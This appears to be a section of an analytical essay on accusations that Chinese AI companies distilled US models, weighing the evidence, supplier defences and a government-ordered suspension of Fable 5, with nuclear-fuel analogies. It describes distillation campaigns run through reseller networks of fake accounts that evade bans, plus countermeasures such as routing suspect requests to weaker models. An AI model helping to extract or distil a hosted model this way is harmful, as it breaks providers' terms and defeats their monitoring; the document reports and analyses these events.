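In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also do it by sending a hosted model many carefully chosen questions and training its own model on the answers. The rival's model then learns some of the hosted model's abilities, even though the rival never gets the weights.

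In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three companies, and Anthropic later accused Alibaba of much larger campaigns.

| Company accused | Period or date disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
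| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 | about 24,000 across all three companies |
| Moonshot | disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million | (as above) |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 on the busiest days |

The first Alibaba figures come from Anthropic's letter to two US senators, as described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The second set comes from Anthropic's September report, as carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The two periods overlap, so the totals should not be added together.

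Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. In the campaign described to the senators, the average account sent about 26 requests a day, no more than a busy programmer might, so the supplier has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending similar requests. By the peak of the later campaign, each account was sending roughly 800 requests a day, which should be much easier to spot.

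The price is unlikely to deter a large company. If each of the 151 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, they would cost about $6 million at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens. By comparison, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Longer answers would cost more, and shared subscriptions would cost less. The buyer would also need chips and a capable model of its own to train.

### How strong is the evidence?

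The US government supported the accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

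China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused the United States of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, the ministry also denied the distillation and argued that the practice was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*.

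The ministry is right that distillation is normal, and Anthropic agrees, but this does not answer the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Anthropic has given detailed reasons for blaming particular companies, including shared payment methods and technical data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that restrict them, and outsiders cannot check its logs.

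The claim about Kimi K3 is harder to assess. Fable 5 was publicly available for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used the data late in training, but it would have had to work fast. The agencies also made at least one mistake with dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither came out until later in 2025.

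Even if every accusation is true, nobody has shown how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure this. The number of exchanges indicates the scale of the effort but doesn't measure how much the resulting model learned.

Fuel supply has no real equivalent to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. Every answer reveals a little about how the original model behaves, while a utility can study reactor fuel for years without learning how to build a centrifuge. The danger is greatest if the rival then publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot does, because the original developer's monitoring and bans do not apply to the new model.

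Suppliers can make distillation harder. Fable's classifiers send suspected distillation requests to a weaker model and notify the user. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers instead, which would be harder for a distiller to notice but could leave an honest customer with worse answers and no explanation. Neither method prevents a rival from buying other people's past conversations with the model, a route that *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as hard to stop.

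### What if the supplier cuts off access?

A customer of a hosted model depends on the developer and on the developer's government. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed the Amazon researchers' findings. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A foreign hospital or ministry could reasonably conclude that it should not rely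 on such a service for anything essential.

Nuclear fuel buyers have the same worry, but stockpiles and the fuel bank in Kazakhstan can keep some of their reactors running during a dispute. AI customers cannot stockpile answers to questions that have not come up yet, but they can switch suppliers much faster than fuel buyers can. In June, Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. Switching helps less when the order comes from a government, because the main alternatives are also American. At about the same time, the United States asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

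Fuel assurances can cover a temporary interruption, but they have never settled whether a country should trust a foreign supplier for decades. Iran still cites its experience with Eurodif as a reason to enrich its own uranium. An AI version of the fuel bank would be harder to set up. A country can draw fuel from the bank without gaining any ability to enrich uranium, but a reserve that kept an AI service running against the supplier's wishes would have to include the model's weights.
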